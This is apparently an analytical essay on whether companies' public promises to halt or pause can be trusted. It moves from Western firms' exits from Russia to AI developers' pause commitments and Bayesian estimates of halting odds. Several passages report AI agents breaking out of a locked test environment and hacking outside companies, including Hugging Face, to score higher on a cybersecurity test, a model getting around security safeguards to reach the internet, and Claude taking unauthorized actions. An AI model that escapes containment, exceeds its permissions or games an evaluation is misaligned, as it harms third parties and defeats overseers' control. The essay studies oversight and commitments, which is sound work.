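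Some companies that wanted to leave Russia couldn't, because the Russian government has to approve sales and steadily tightened its conditions. The Conversation's *Four reasons why western companies have been trapped in Russia* describes how the brewer Carlsberg struggled to sell its Russian business until the government seized it in August 2023. Russia.Post counts 202 exit deals in 2022, 111 in 2023, 63 in 2024 and 23 in 2025. wiiw's *Foreign Capital in Russia* (2024) attributes much of the slowdown to the tighter rules.

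Companies could usually leave in the first months but might be prevented from leaving later, so a promise to leave became less credible the longer a company delayed. According to the KSE Institute (2026), the ratio of companies leaving to companies staying has barely changed for 46 months. Companies' actions in the first few months would therefore have been the best guide to which announcements were serious.

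### When the announcement is enough

*Geopolitical Pressure, Consumer Demand, and Corporate Responses* (Kanchanasakdichai, Liaukonytė and Žaldokas, 2026) examines what made companies follow through on announced withdrawals from Russia. It covers 220 consumer-facing companies with shops, restaurants or hotels in the United States, none of which faced direct sanctions on their Russian business. The study recorded each week whether a company was staying, had announced a withdrawal, or had exited. Of the 204 companies in the main analysis, 144 made at least a partial exit. Only 43 of the full 220 left completely.

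The Yale list classed some companies as having curtailed operations by March 8, 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. These companies later exited Russia at four to six times the weekly rate of companies not on the list. Once the researchers accounted for this classification and for public attention, an earlier announcement made no clear difference to the rate of exit. In a smaller sample with detailed figures on Russian revenue and staff, companies that had made announcements exited somewhat faster, though the evidence is weak. The comparison also understates how much announcements revealed, because Yale's classification relied on public statements.

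The list let anyone compare companies at a glance, and companies that attracted unusual attention on the social network X when the list came out were quicker to leave. Public pressure seems to have worked, which supports the reputation models, in which outsiders must notice a broken promise before they can punish it.

After a company announced its withdrawal, attention had the opposite effect. Companies left more slowly when the announcement drew more attention and when their share price did better in the following days. Each additional percentage point of share-price gain was associated with a weekly chance of exit about 16 percent lower. Kanchanasakdichai and colleagues suggest that companies were testing whether the announcement alone would satisfy people. If so, this is the time-inconsistency problem that Stein described for central banks, because companies lost a reason to leave once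 outsiders had rewarded the announcement.

The finding has other possible explanations. Companies with large, complicated Russian businesses may have drawn more attention and needed longer to sell. Investors may have favored companies they expected to hold out for a good price. In a parallel sample that used sales of packaged goods, the share-price effect disappeared, though the effect of attention remained. The finding is suggestive, and it gives outsiders a practical reason to withhold some praise until a company has acted.

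It is also unclear how much companies lost by staying. Sonnenfeld and colleagues cite an earlier Yale analysis in which shareholders rewarded companies for withdrawing, with each step up the grading scale bringing 1 to 2 percent in extra returns in the month after the invasion. Kanchanasakdichai and colleagues find that share prices reacted little when the list itself came out. Listed companies that stayed lost about 12 percent of weekly US consumer spending on their products, but the loss fell mainly on the biggest brands, and the data on packaged goods show no boycott. Many smaller companies may have faced almost no penalty for doing nothing.

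### Comparing the rates

The table lists results comparing promises with actions. All the experimental rates come from games where the other side could never be sure someone had cheated.

| What was announced | Cost of following through | Who could check | Share carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, in a free-form note (Charness and Dufwenberg) | $4 | Only the experimenters | 79% |
| Cooperation, to the same partner (Vanberg) | €4 | Only the experimenters | 73% |
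| Cooperation, clearly promised by an individual (Nielsen and colleagues) | $4 | Only the experimenters | 60% |
| Cooperation, clearly promised by a team (Nielsen and colleagues) | $4 per member | The experimenters and the teammate | 27% |
| Leaving Russia or suspending business there (Kyiv School of Economics) | Russian profits, and often a sale at a loss | Press, public trackers | 29% had left completely by July 2026 |
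| Leaving Russia, large companies that had decided to go (UNITED24 Media) | Russian profits, and often a sale at a loss | Press, public trackers | About 90% by the end of 2024 |

The first three rates range from 60 to 79 percent, even though they come from nearly the same decision. The studies used different populations and defined a promise differently. Charness and Dufwenberg counted any statement of intent, while Nielsen and colleagues counted only clear promises. A single study's rate is therefore a poor guide to other settings, especially for companies.

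All these rates also describe people and companies that chose to make a promise. Those who expect a promise to be easy to keep are more likely to make one, so the rates are weak evidence of what would happen if a regulator required every company to promise. This selection can have less effect in Vanberg's experiment, because 79 percent of players promised to cooperate. It could have a much larger effect among the companies in Russia, because most of those in the Kyiv database never announced that they would leave.

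The costs differ even more. Sonnenfeld and colleagues report that most multinationals earned only a tiny part of their revenue in Russia. An AI developer that halted would stop work on the products from which it expects most of its future revenue. Journalists could also see whether a restaurant in Moscow had closed, whereas a developer can keep training a model without anyone outside noticing. Both differences make a promise to halt harder to rely on than a promise to leave Russia.

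## What AI developers have said about halting, and what followed

AI developers and journalists use the word "pause" for actions that differ greatly in how much they require a developer to give up. Halting means no longer developing more capable models, slowing down means taking longer to develop them, and delaying means putting off a single step, such as a training run or a product launch, before carrying on. Since 2023, developers have said a good deal about slowing and delaying but less about halting, and their statements about halting have nearly always been conditional.

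### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, agreed to voluntary safety commitments. Each promised to set thresholds for severe risks and explain how it would stay below them. According to the text in ETO's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they also promised, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

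The companies write the thresholds themselves and judge whether their safeguards have reduced the risk far enough. The UK government, which co-hosted the summit, said the companies would take input on the thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. A company that sets a high threshold, or takes an optimistic view of its safeguards, may never have to act on the promise. To catch a company breaking the promise, an outsider would need to know that the company had judged a model too dangerous and built it anyway.

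This promise applies to one model or system at a time, so a company can also keep it without halting. The company could abandon a dangerous model and start on another that is just as capable but easier to control.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had already made a more specific promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. This promise did not depend on what competitors did.

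Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards in May 2025, mainly to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It says the burden was reasonable. Anthropic therefore kept its promise when the stakes for the company were fairly low, which is weak evidence of what it would have done if it had been unable to put the safeguards in place.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without the promise. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. The US government had shown little interest in safety rules. Some of the strictest safeguards might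 be impossible for one company to build, and Anthropic cites a report from the research institute RAND that describes the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

The new policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also argues that if one developer paused while others kept going, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast", the image behind the term "Odyssean". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also told Business Insider it made the decision because of "heightened competition" and weak regulation.

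Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything.

In its defense, Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and it announced the change openly before its models reached the levels where a pause seemed likely. But people who valued the old promise cared most about whether Anthropic would stop when rivals were pressing ahead and stopping would hurt. In 2023 Anthropic could foresee strong competition, and a promise that lapsed once that competition arrived would have reassured few people. The critics seem right about what the old promise was worth, even if Anthropic is also right that pausing alone would do harm.

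### What replaced it

The February policy still promises to delay development in some situations involving a "highly capable" model. For now, that means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may resume earlier if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's precautions fall short of theirs.

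Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for dropping the old promise, and it may well be the most likely one. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. With gaps that short, Anthropic could seldom be sure that nobody was about to catch up. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either promise applies.

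Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the company's safety case is good enough. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, must also approve it.

The board can also change the policy, after consulting the trust, and publish the new text on the day it takes effect. Anthropic lists three further versions between April 2 and May 26, 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible when models change this fast, but it means outsiders who rely on a particular clause have to keep checking that it is still there.

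### Asking for the option to slow down

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a pause worldwide. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first leading developer to do so explicitly. The company disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of its internal code, and it warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the concern is that once models' improvement no longer depends on the pace of human researchers, they could advance faster than governments can respond.

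In its June statement, Anthropic asked for an option that didn't exist yet. It named no test result or date at which it would itself stop, so it could hardly break its word. OpenAI's published principles are similarly open-ended. The company expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work", but the principles don't specify how anyone would recognize such a period.

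On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios.

A week later, employees of several leading developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and soon numbered more than 1,200 (Fortune, 2026). Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

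Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the statement asks for preparations for slowing down and doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. It also avoids the word "pause". Daniel Eth, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine.

Employees risked little by signing when their company's leaders had signed or helped with the text. Some of the personal comments that accompany the statement are more informative than the signatures. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". An employee has no obvious reason to exaggerate his employer's unwillingness to stop, so outsiders should give this comment more weight than a company's assurance that it would stop. It is still one person's opinion, and *Pacing the Frontier* presents all such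 comments as personal views.

### September 12

Within nine hours on Saturday, September 12, leaders of four rival developers backed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. US Eastern time. An hour later Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

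In the essay they endorsed, Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means companies taking enough time to make their models safe and to let outside evaluators confirm that they are. Every step in his plan except hosting evaluators requires coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then between governments worldwide.

Amodei also argues that if democracies slowed down on their own by more than their companies' lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He now believes that, within the limit set by that lead, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

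None of the three endorsements Berkowitz quotes includes a trigger or a date. They resemble the announcements in the Manchester experiment, which players often broke when they had a reason to bluff. Still, a developer that fears slowing down alone learns something useful when its rivals publicly say they favor a slower pace, because each of them would face some embarrassment if it then raced ahead.

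That night David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was either an election stunt or "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favor the companies being regulated.

Sacks was asking for a costly signal, and a company that passed his test would be more credible. Failing it would be weaker evidence of insincerity, because sincere and insincere companies could both have ignored him. In the stag hunt, a developer that sincerely wants a joint slowdown still keeps going if it doubts that its rival will join.

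The companies took some steps without a new law. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The Verge's *OpenAI hit the brakes. Now what?* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models OpenAI intended to deploy. OpenAI was also postponing its largest planned reinforcement learning run. These accounts may describe some of the same delays, and all of them concern particular training work.

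Altman had also said in an interview that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. OpenAI would therefore not have to address prospective public shareholders, as Anthropic did in its prospectus. Google DeepMind's actions are harder to reconcile with its chair's endorsement. Constantin reports that on November 29 it credited AI self-improvement for the progress of its Gemini models, although uncontrolled self-improvement was one of the two dangers that had prompted Amodei's essay.

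### "We would stop"

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, contains the plainest sentence about halting. He says he believes it is possible to build AI safely and adds in parentheses, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Unlike the February policy, this sentence includes no condition about competitors.

The trigger is a belief that outsiders can't observe directly and that Anthropic's leaders have strong reasons not to form, because they would lose most of what they have built if they halted. They could remain sincerely optimistic through a series of failed tests if each failure looked fixable. Evaluators inside the company might notice if its senior researchers had lost hope, but the sentence is unclear about whose belief counts and how firm it must be. Leaders who thought safe development was 80 percent likely to succeed could truthfully say they believed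 in it and carry on, even though everyone else might find a 20 percent chance of failure unacceptable.

Anthropic announced other measures with clearer terms alongside its training delay. Constantin reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, which delayed some launches. The company could still train models and use them internally during this pause.

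Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research aimed at improving later models. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the wait may grow longer. If the company finishes such a model every four months, its researchers go without their newest model about 12 percent of the time. They can still use the previous one, so their work slows by less than 12 percent. This is the easiest of Anthropic's promises about its pace for an evaluator to check, because records of computer use would show whether anyone had used the model too early.

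On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz. They want these limits to evolve, which might only slow progress, whereas a fixed limit would halt it once models reached that limit.

### A pause that depends on China

Six days later, in a post on X on December 6, Amodei said that the US industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He called the chances of China joining "very low" and added, "but we should try". Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that the pause would also have to be verifiable.

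Amodei considers a global slowdown more realistic. In his scenario, democracies would hold China back with security measures and export controls, and China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's power.

By Amodei's own account, a pause on these terms is very unlikely because it requires China's agreement. The December post is also hard to reconcile with his November essay. In the essay he called pausing "undesirable" as well as infeasible, but in the post he thought a global pause worth attempting. He may have had a one-sided pause in mind in November. Under the November sentence "we would stop", Anthropic would stop if its leaders lost faith that AI could be developed safely, even if China kept building, but in December he argued that American developers shouldn't stop alone. These positions can both hold if the December advice applies only while safe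 development still looks possible.

These passages describe the likelihood of stopping in words rather than percentages. "Very low" could mean 1 percent or 10 percent, and it describes China's choice, not Anthropic's. Outsiders who want the odds that a developer would halt have to estimate them themselves.

The next table compares the statements that commit a developer to something or set terms for a pause. It omits the June call and the employees' statement because they are requests for others to act.

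| Statement | Trigger | Who judges | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Safeguards can't keep a model's risks below a threshold | Each company | Building or releasing that model anyway |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 to February 2026 | Models reach the next level before the safeguards are ready | Anthropic | Continuing without the safeguards |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | A highly capable model, plus either a clear lead or uniformly careful competitors | Anthropic | Not delaying |
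| "We would stop", November 2026 | Anthropic no longer believes AI can be built safely | Anthropic | Continuing despite that belief |
| 14-day wait, November 2026 | Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier | Anthropic | Using it too early to improve later models |
| Amodei on a global pause, December 2026 | A verifiable global pause that includes China | Unspecified | Opposing or refusing to join such a pause |

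In 2023 and 2024, the triggers for halting concerned a company's own models. Several later ones also depend on competitors or China. Outsiders may find it easier to see whether China has joined a pause than whether a model has crossed a threshold inside a company, but an easily checked trigger gives little protection if it will probably never occur.

### How well developers kept other promises

Outsiders can look at how AI companies have handled voluntary promises on subjects other than halting. In 2023, 15 companies made eight such promises to the White House, including ones to test models for dangers, protect model weights and report the models' limitations. Apple joined in July 2024.

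In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using phrases from the original text, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

The average score was 53 percent, or about 16 of the 30 points. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent, though Apple had been a signatory for only five months by the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, took the top six places. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

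These scores measure what companies documented, which may differ a lot from what they did. A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Companies also have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret. Some signatories hardly develop models, so a promise to protect model weights didn't fit them well. A company could also earn a point for work it would have done without any promise, or for describing a practice that it didn't follow consistently. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show a company had kept them.

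The same method would reveal even less about a promise to halt. A company that hasn't reached its stated condition for halting has nothing to document, and one that reached it and continued would have a strong reason not to publish that.

### Sincerity and strategy

Some of what developers have done is hard to explain as mere publicity. OpenAI stopped part of its training, and Anthropic postponed its next training run and let in outside evaluators, while both had strong commercial reasons to hurry. Anthropic also publicly dropped its promise to pause. A cynical company might have done better to keep the promise, enjoy the goodwill and withdraw it only when the condition for pausing was nearly met. Anthropic's explanation, that pausing alone would do harm, also fits the stag hunt model.

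The timing suggests more calculation. Removing the promise in February spared Anthropic from explaining it to investors later in the year, and the June call for a pause mechanism came days after the company applied to sell shares. The September endorsements came 52 days before the midterm elections, when some members of Congress wanted a crackdown and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. Much of what the companies request would also bind their competitors.

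Managers can fear AI and still prefer rules that suit their company, so both explanations are probably partly right. Strategy better explains when the companies spoke, while sincerity better explains the delays, because a little goodwill seems too small a benefit to justify losing six weeks when the leaders are only months apart. But the delays only show that developers will give up weeks, and a developer that halts could lose its place in the industry. The evidence would be stronger if a developer met a condition for stopping that it had published in advance, and stopped while its rivals kept training. OpenAI's pause after the July break-ins was a real stop, but by Altman's account the incident forced it.

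## How to update on a developer's stated odds of halting

Before a developer meets its own condition for halting, outsiders have to decide how far to trust it. Their evidence is limited to promises, delays and perhaps stated odds, which they can combine using Bayes' rule. All inputs in the calculations below are illustrative.

### From a promise to an estimate

Suppose there are two types of developer. Even a committed one halts only 70 percent of the time when the trigger occurs, because its managers may lose their nerve or its board may overrule them. An uncommitted one halts 5 percent of the time, perhaps because the failed test also frightens its customers. If an outsider thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a particular developer is committed, the chance that it halts is

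$$0.20\times0.70+0.80\times0.05=0.18$$

The developer now promises to halt. A developer loses nothing by promising, so most developers of either type would do it, say 95 percent of committed ones and 80 percent of uncommitted ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. The chance that the developer is committed rises from 20 to 23 percent, and the chance that it halts rises from 18 to 20 percent.

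Then the developer does something expensive. Among developers that have made the promise, 60 percent of committed ones would do this but only 10 percent of uncommitted ones, a likelihood ratio of 6. The odds that the developer is committed become

$$\frac{0.20}{0.80}\times\frac{0.95}{0.80}\times\frac{0.60}{0.10}\approx1.78$$

which is a probability of 64 percent. The chance that it halts is now 0.64 × 0.70 + 0.36 × 0.05, or about 47 percent.

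| What the outsider has seen | Chance the developer is committed | Chance it halts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 18% |
| A promise | 23% | 20% |
| A promise and the costly act | 64% | 47% |
| A promise, but no costly act | 12% | 13% |
| No promise when one was expected | 6% | 9% |

If a developer promises to halt and then passes up a real opportunity to back the promise with action, the estimated probability that it will halt falls below the initial 18 percent.

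Most of the increase in the estimate comes from the costly act, and a likelihood ratio of 6 is hard to achieve. In the earlier example, where a halt cost 60, a delay with a net cost of 6 had a ratio of only 1.1, and one with a net cost of 36 had a ratio of 2.5. A ratio of 6 would take a net cost of 50, which is most of the cost of an actual halt. If the act is a few weeks' delay with a ratio of 1.1, the estimate rises from 20 percent to 21 percent instead of 47 percent.

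### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows the developer's chance of halting, given both the promise and the costly act, when we change one input at a time. With the original inputs, that chance is 47 percent.

| Input | Lower value | Result | Higher value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial chance that the developer is committed (20%) | 10% | 34% | 40% | 59% |
| How often committed developers halt (70%) | 50% | 34% | 90% | 59% |
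| How often uncommitted developers halt (5%) | 1% | 45% | 15% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio of the promise (1.2) | 1 | 44% | 1.9 | 53% |
| Likelihood ratio of the costly act (6) | 2 | 29% | 12 | 56% |

A ratio of 1.9 means that only half of uncommitted developers would make the promise, and even then the promise makes little difference. Outsiders tend to ask whether the managers are sincere, so they can easily overlook how often committed developers halt. Evidence of sincerity cannot raise the estimate above the rate at which sincere developers follow through. If committed developers halted only 27 percent of the time, the rate at which teams kept clear promises in the Ohio State experiment, the final estimate would be 19 percent.

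### Whether the trigger occurs and the developer admits it

These estimates assume that the trigger has occurred and that the managers accept that it has. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that one of the developer's models becomes dangerous in the specified way within three years, and a 60 percent chance that the developer recognizes this if it happens. The chance of a halt within three years is then

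$$0.30\times0.60\times0.47\approx0.08$$

With no promise or costly act, it would be 3.2 percent, and the promise alone would raise it to 3.6 percent.

An inspector should care less about the odds of halting than about the chance that a dangerous model appears and the developer carries on. Low odds of halting can be acceptable, since a developer whose models never become dangerous has no reason to halt. The promise and the costly act together reduce the chance of carrying on with a dangerous model from 27 to 22 percent. Raising the chance of recognizing such a model from 60 to 90 percent would reduce it further, to 17 percent, so better testing can be worth about as much as strong evidence of sincerity.

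Recognition that a trigger has been met depends heavily on how the developer words it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some model work in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "critical" threshold in its safety framework. A trigger that applies whenever the developer can't rule out a danger will be met sooner than one that requires proof. But OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time, so outsiders couldn't be sure that the same threshold would apply to the next model.

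Developers can also misjudge how close they are to a pause. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that about two weeks later the company had paused some training. The earlier statement was conditional, so it wasn't necessarily false, but the pause would have surprised anyone who had read it as a forecast.

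### Promises that wait for an unlikely event

Amodei's position in December 2026 was that the American industry should pause only as part of a verifiable global move that included China. In June, Anthropic had said that a real pause would need several companies in several countries to stop at the same time under rules everyone could verify, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the US government agrees to this, a 20 percent chance that China then agrees, and, if both agree, a 50 percent chance that they find a workable way to check. The chance of a global pause is then 2 percent.

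If a global pause came about, most developers would join, since their rivals would be stopping too. Suppose 95 percent of committed developers and 60 percent of uncommitted ones would join. Before the developer says anything, the chance that it stops as part of a global pause is 1.34 percent. A promise with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises this to 1.36 percent. Proof that the developer was committed would raise it only to 1.9 percent.

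A conditional promise can still be useful if it makes the outside event more likely. If the promise helped diplomats raise the chance of a global pause from 2 to 3 percent, the chance that the developer stops would rise to about 2 percent. That increase is more than 30 times as large as the one outsiders get from treating the promise as evidence of the developer's type. Outsiders should therefore judge such a promise mainly by whether it helps bring about a pause.

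### Reading "60 percent"

Suppose a developer says there is a 60 percent chance that it would halt. Outsiders may learn no more from that figure than they would from "fairly likely", even though nobody knows the developer better than its own managers. As the interval model showed, a biased sender can credibly convey only a coarse range.

The stated odds are probably also too high. Receivers in Kartik's model of lying costs can correct for this because they know how much senders inflate their claims. Kartik gives the example of brokerage analysts, who tend to inflate their recommendations on shares of companies their firm does business with. Investors can compare thousands of those recommendations with later prices, but no such record exists for halting. An outsider who thinks developers overstate their odds by 5 to 40 points can conclude only that "60 percent" means between 20 and 55 percent.

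When lying carries no penalty, it's better to treat the stated number as a message and ask which type of developer would be more likely to send it. If 30 percent of committed developers would publish a figure near 60 and 20 percent of uncommitted ones would, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the outsider's estimate rises from 18 to 23 percent. The calculation doesn't use the 60 itself. A higher figure could even lower the estimate. If 30 percent of committed developers and 40 percent of uncommitted ones would claim to be 95 percent sure, the estimate should fall from 18 to 15 percent after that claim.

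### Scoring the number afterwards

We can judge a weather forecaster's skill by comparing stated chances of rain with what happens, because the forecaster can't make it rain. A developer decides whether to halt, so the same comparison mixes foresight with follow-through, and the developer can improve its score by changing its decision to match its forecast. One common score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A developer that states a 95 percent chance of halting and then halts scores 0.0025, which is nearly perfect, and so does one that states a 5 percent chance and carries on building a dangerous model.

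A single event can provide some evidence about whether a developer's stated odds are honest, but it can't show that the developer is well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 60 percent chance happen about 60 percent of the time. Suppose an outsider thinks a stated 60 percent chance of halting is equally likely to be honest or to hide a true chance of 5 percent. A halt is 12 times as likely if the figure is honest, so it would raise the outsider's confidence in the figure from 50 to 92 percent. If the developer carried on instead, that confidence would fall from 50 to 30 percent. The developer could reply that it had always said there was a 40 percent chance of carrying on, and the outsider couldn't prove that the figure was dishonest.

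Smaller exaggerations are much harder to detect. An outsider would need to see about 24 decisions to tell a true chance of 60 percent from one of 40 percent, if the gap must equal two standard errors. A developer is unlikely to face that many decisions about halting. It could also give odds on questions that come up more often, such as whether a delayed training run will start on its new date. Outsiders could then check whether its managers can predict the company's behavior, but not whether they would accept the losses from a halt.

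### Odds from people who don't make the decision

In a prediction market, people bet on events, and the price of a bet is a rough estimate of the event's probability. Bettors have less reason than a developer to make the developer look cautious, so market prices could help an outsider choose a starting estimate. But the odds depend on what the bet counts as a pause.

The prediction market Kalshi offered a contract that pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses development or training "on any model", or any other AI research, for safety reasons. Its price was 10 percent in early June 2026, according to ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* OpenAI's partial pause in August seems to fit the contract's wording, although the company kept developing more capable models. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce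 that they are pausing* (2024) was stricter because it covered a pause on all training runs above a certain size. Forecasters gave that a 2.5 percent chance in mid-2025.

By October 10, after the summer's partial pauses, bettors on another market put the chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of the month at 40 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). The rise from 2.5 to 40 percent reflects new events as well as different definitions, so it doesn't show that a halt became sixteen times as likely. None of these bets was on whether a developer would stop building more capable models after a specified failure.

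The Kalshi price also reflected only about $5,000 in total trading by early June. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* notes that the rules bar the four companies' employees, and anyone with inside information, from betting. That prevents insiders from profiting from a decision they help make, but it also keeps the best-informed people out of the market.

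### When the statement changes the odds

So far the promise has revealed information about the developer without changing what it does. But breaking a public promise can be embarrassing or expensive, which gives the developer a reason to keep it. Suppose this adds 5 percentage points to the chance of halting for both types, so committed developers halt 75 percent of the time and uncommitted ones 10 percent. The estimate after a promise is then 25 percent instead of 20. Of the 7-point rise from the original 18 percent, 2 points come from what the promise reveals and 5 from the added reason to halt.

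Employees can impose part of that penalty by leaving. Axios reports that Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused in August. Altman also justified the pause by citing the company's past statements, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety. This suggests that those statements had some influence on the decision, though OpenAI might have paused without them.

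A developer's stated odds of halting can change the real odds if people make plans around them. Suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance of halting if everyone expects it to carry on, and each 10-point rise in outsiders' belief that it will halt adds 6 points to the real chance. If outsiders believed an announcement of 60 percent, the real chance would be 46 percent. Outsiders who worked this out would lower their belief to 46, which would lower the real chance to about 38, and so on. The two match only at 25 percent, so announcing 60 percent can't raise the real chance to 60.

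The result is different if people react all at once. Suppose the chance of a halt is 20 percent but would jump to 60 if outsiders put it above 50, because enough senior researchers would then pledge to resign rather than continue. Both 20 and 60 percent are self-consistent, since each is accurate if outsiders believe it. An announcement of 60 percent is therefore accurate only if people believe it, much like a promise in the stag hunt. An outsider can check for this by asking whether anyone has made a pledge or signed a contract that depends on the developer halting. Belief can also lower the chance of a halt if it leads an inspector to relax her supervision.

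### Several developers saying the same thing

Four leaders endorsed a slower pace on September 12. Suppose an outsider had put the chance that the leading developers would really slow down together at 20 percent, and gave one unprompted endorsement a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If all four endorsements were unprompted and independent, their combined ratio would be about 5, which would raise the estimate to 56 percent.

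These endorsements were not independent. The last three referred to Amodei or his essay, and the four companies faced the same threat of a crackdown. Once the first leader had spoken, joining in was easy and staying silent might have looked bad. If 90 percent of serious leaders and 80 percent of the others would then have joined in, each later endorsement had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. The four endorsements together would raise the estimate to 35 percent.

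Musk's endorsement deserves somewhat more weight than the others because, as Berkowitz observes, he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. An endorsement is less informative when it comes from someone who always signs such calls.

Joint documents are even closer to a single piece of evidence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House accord in September. All six had the same reason to please the government, so counting their signatures separately adds little.

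One developer's actions can also depend on another's. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic partially paused training about two weeks after OpenAI did, and that both companies stopped some reinforcement learning. A developer gives up less by pausing when its main rival has already paused. But Anthropic also had its own reason, because its AI agents had taken unauthorized actions on the internet. An outsider should therefore give its pause less weight than an unprompted one, but not dismiss it.

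### Silence and retractions

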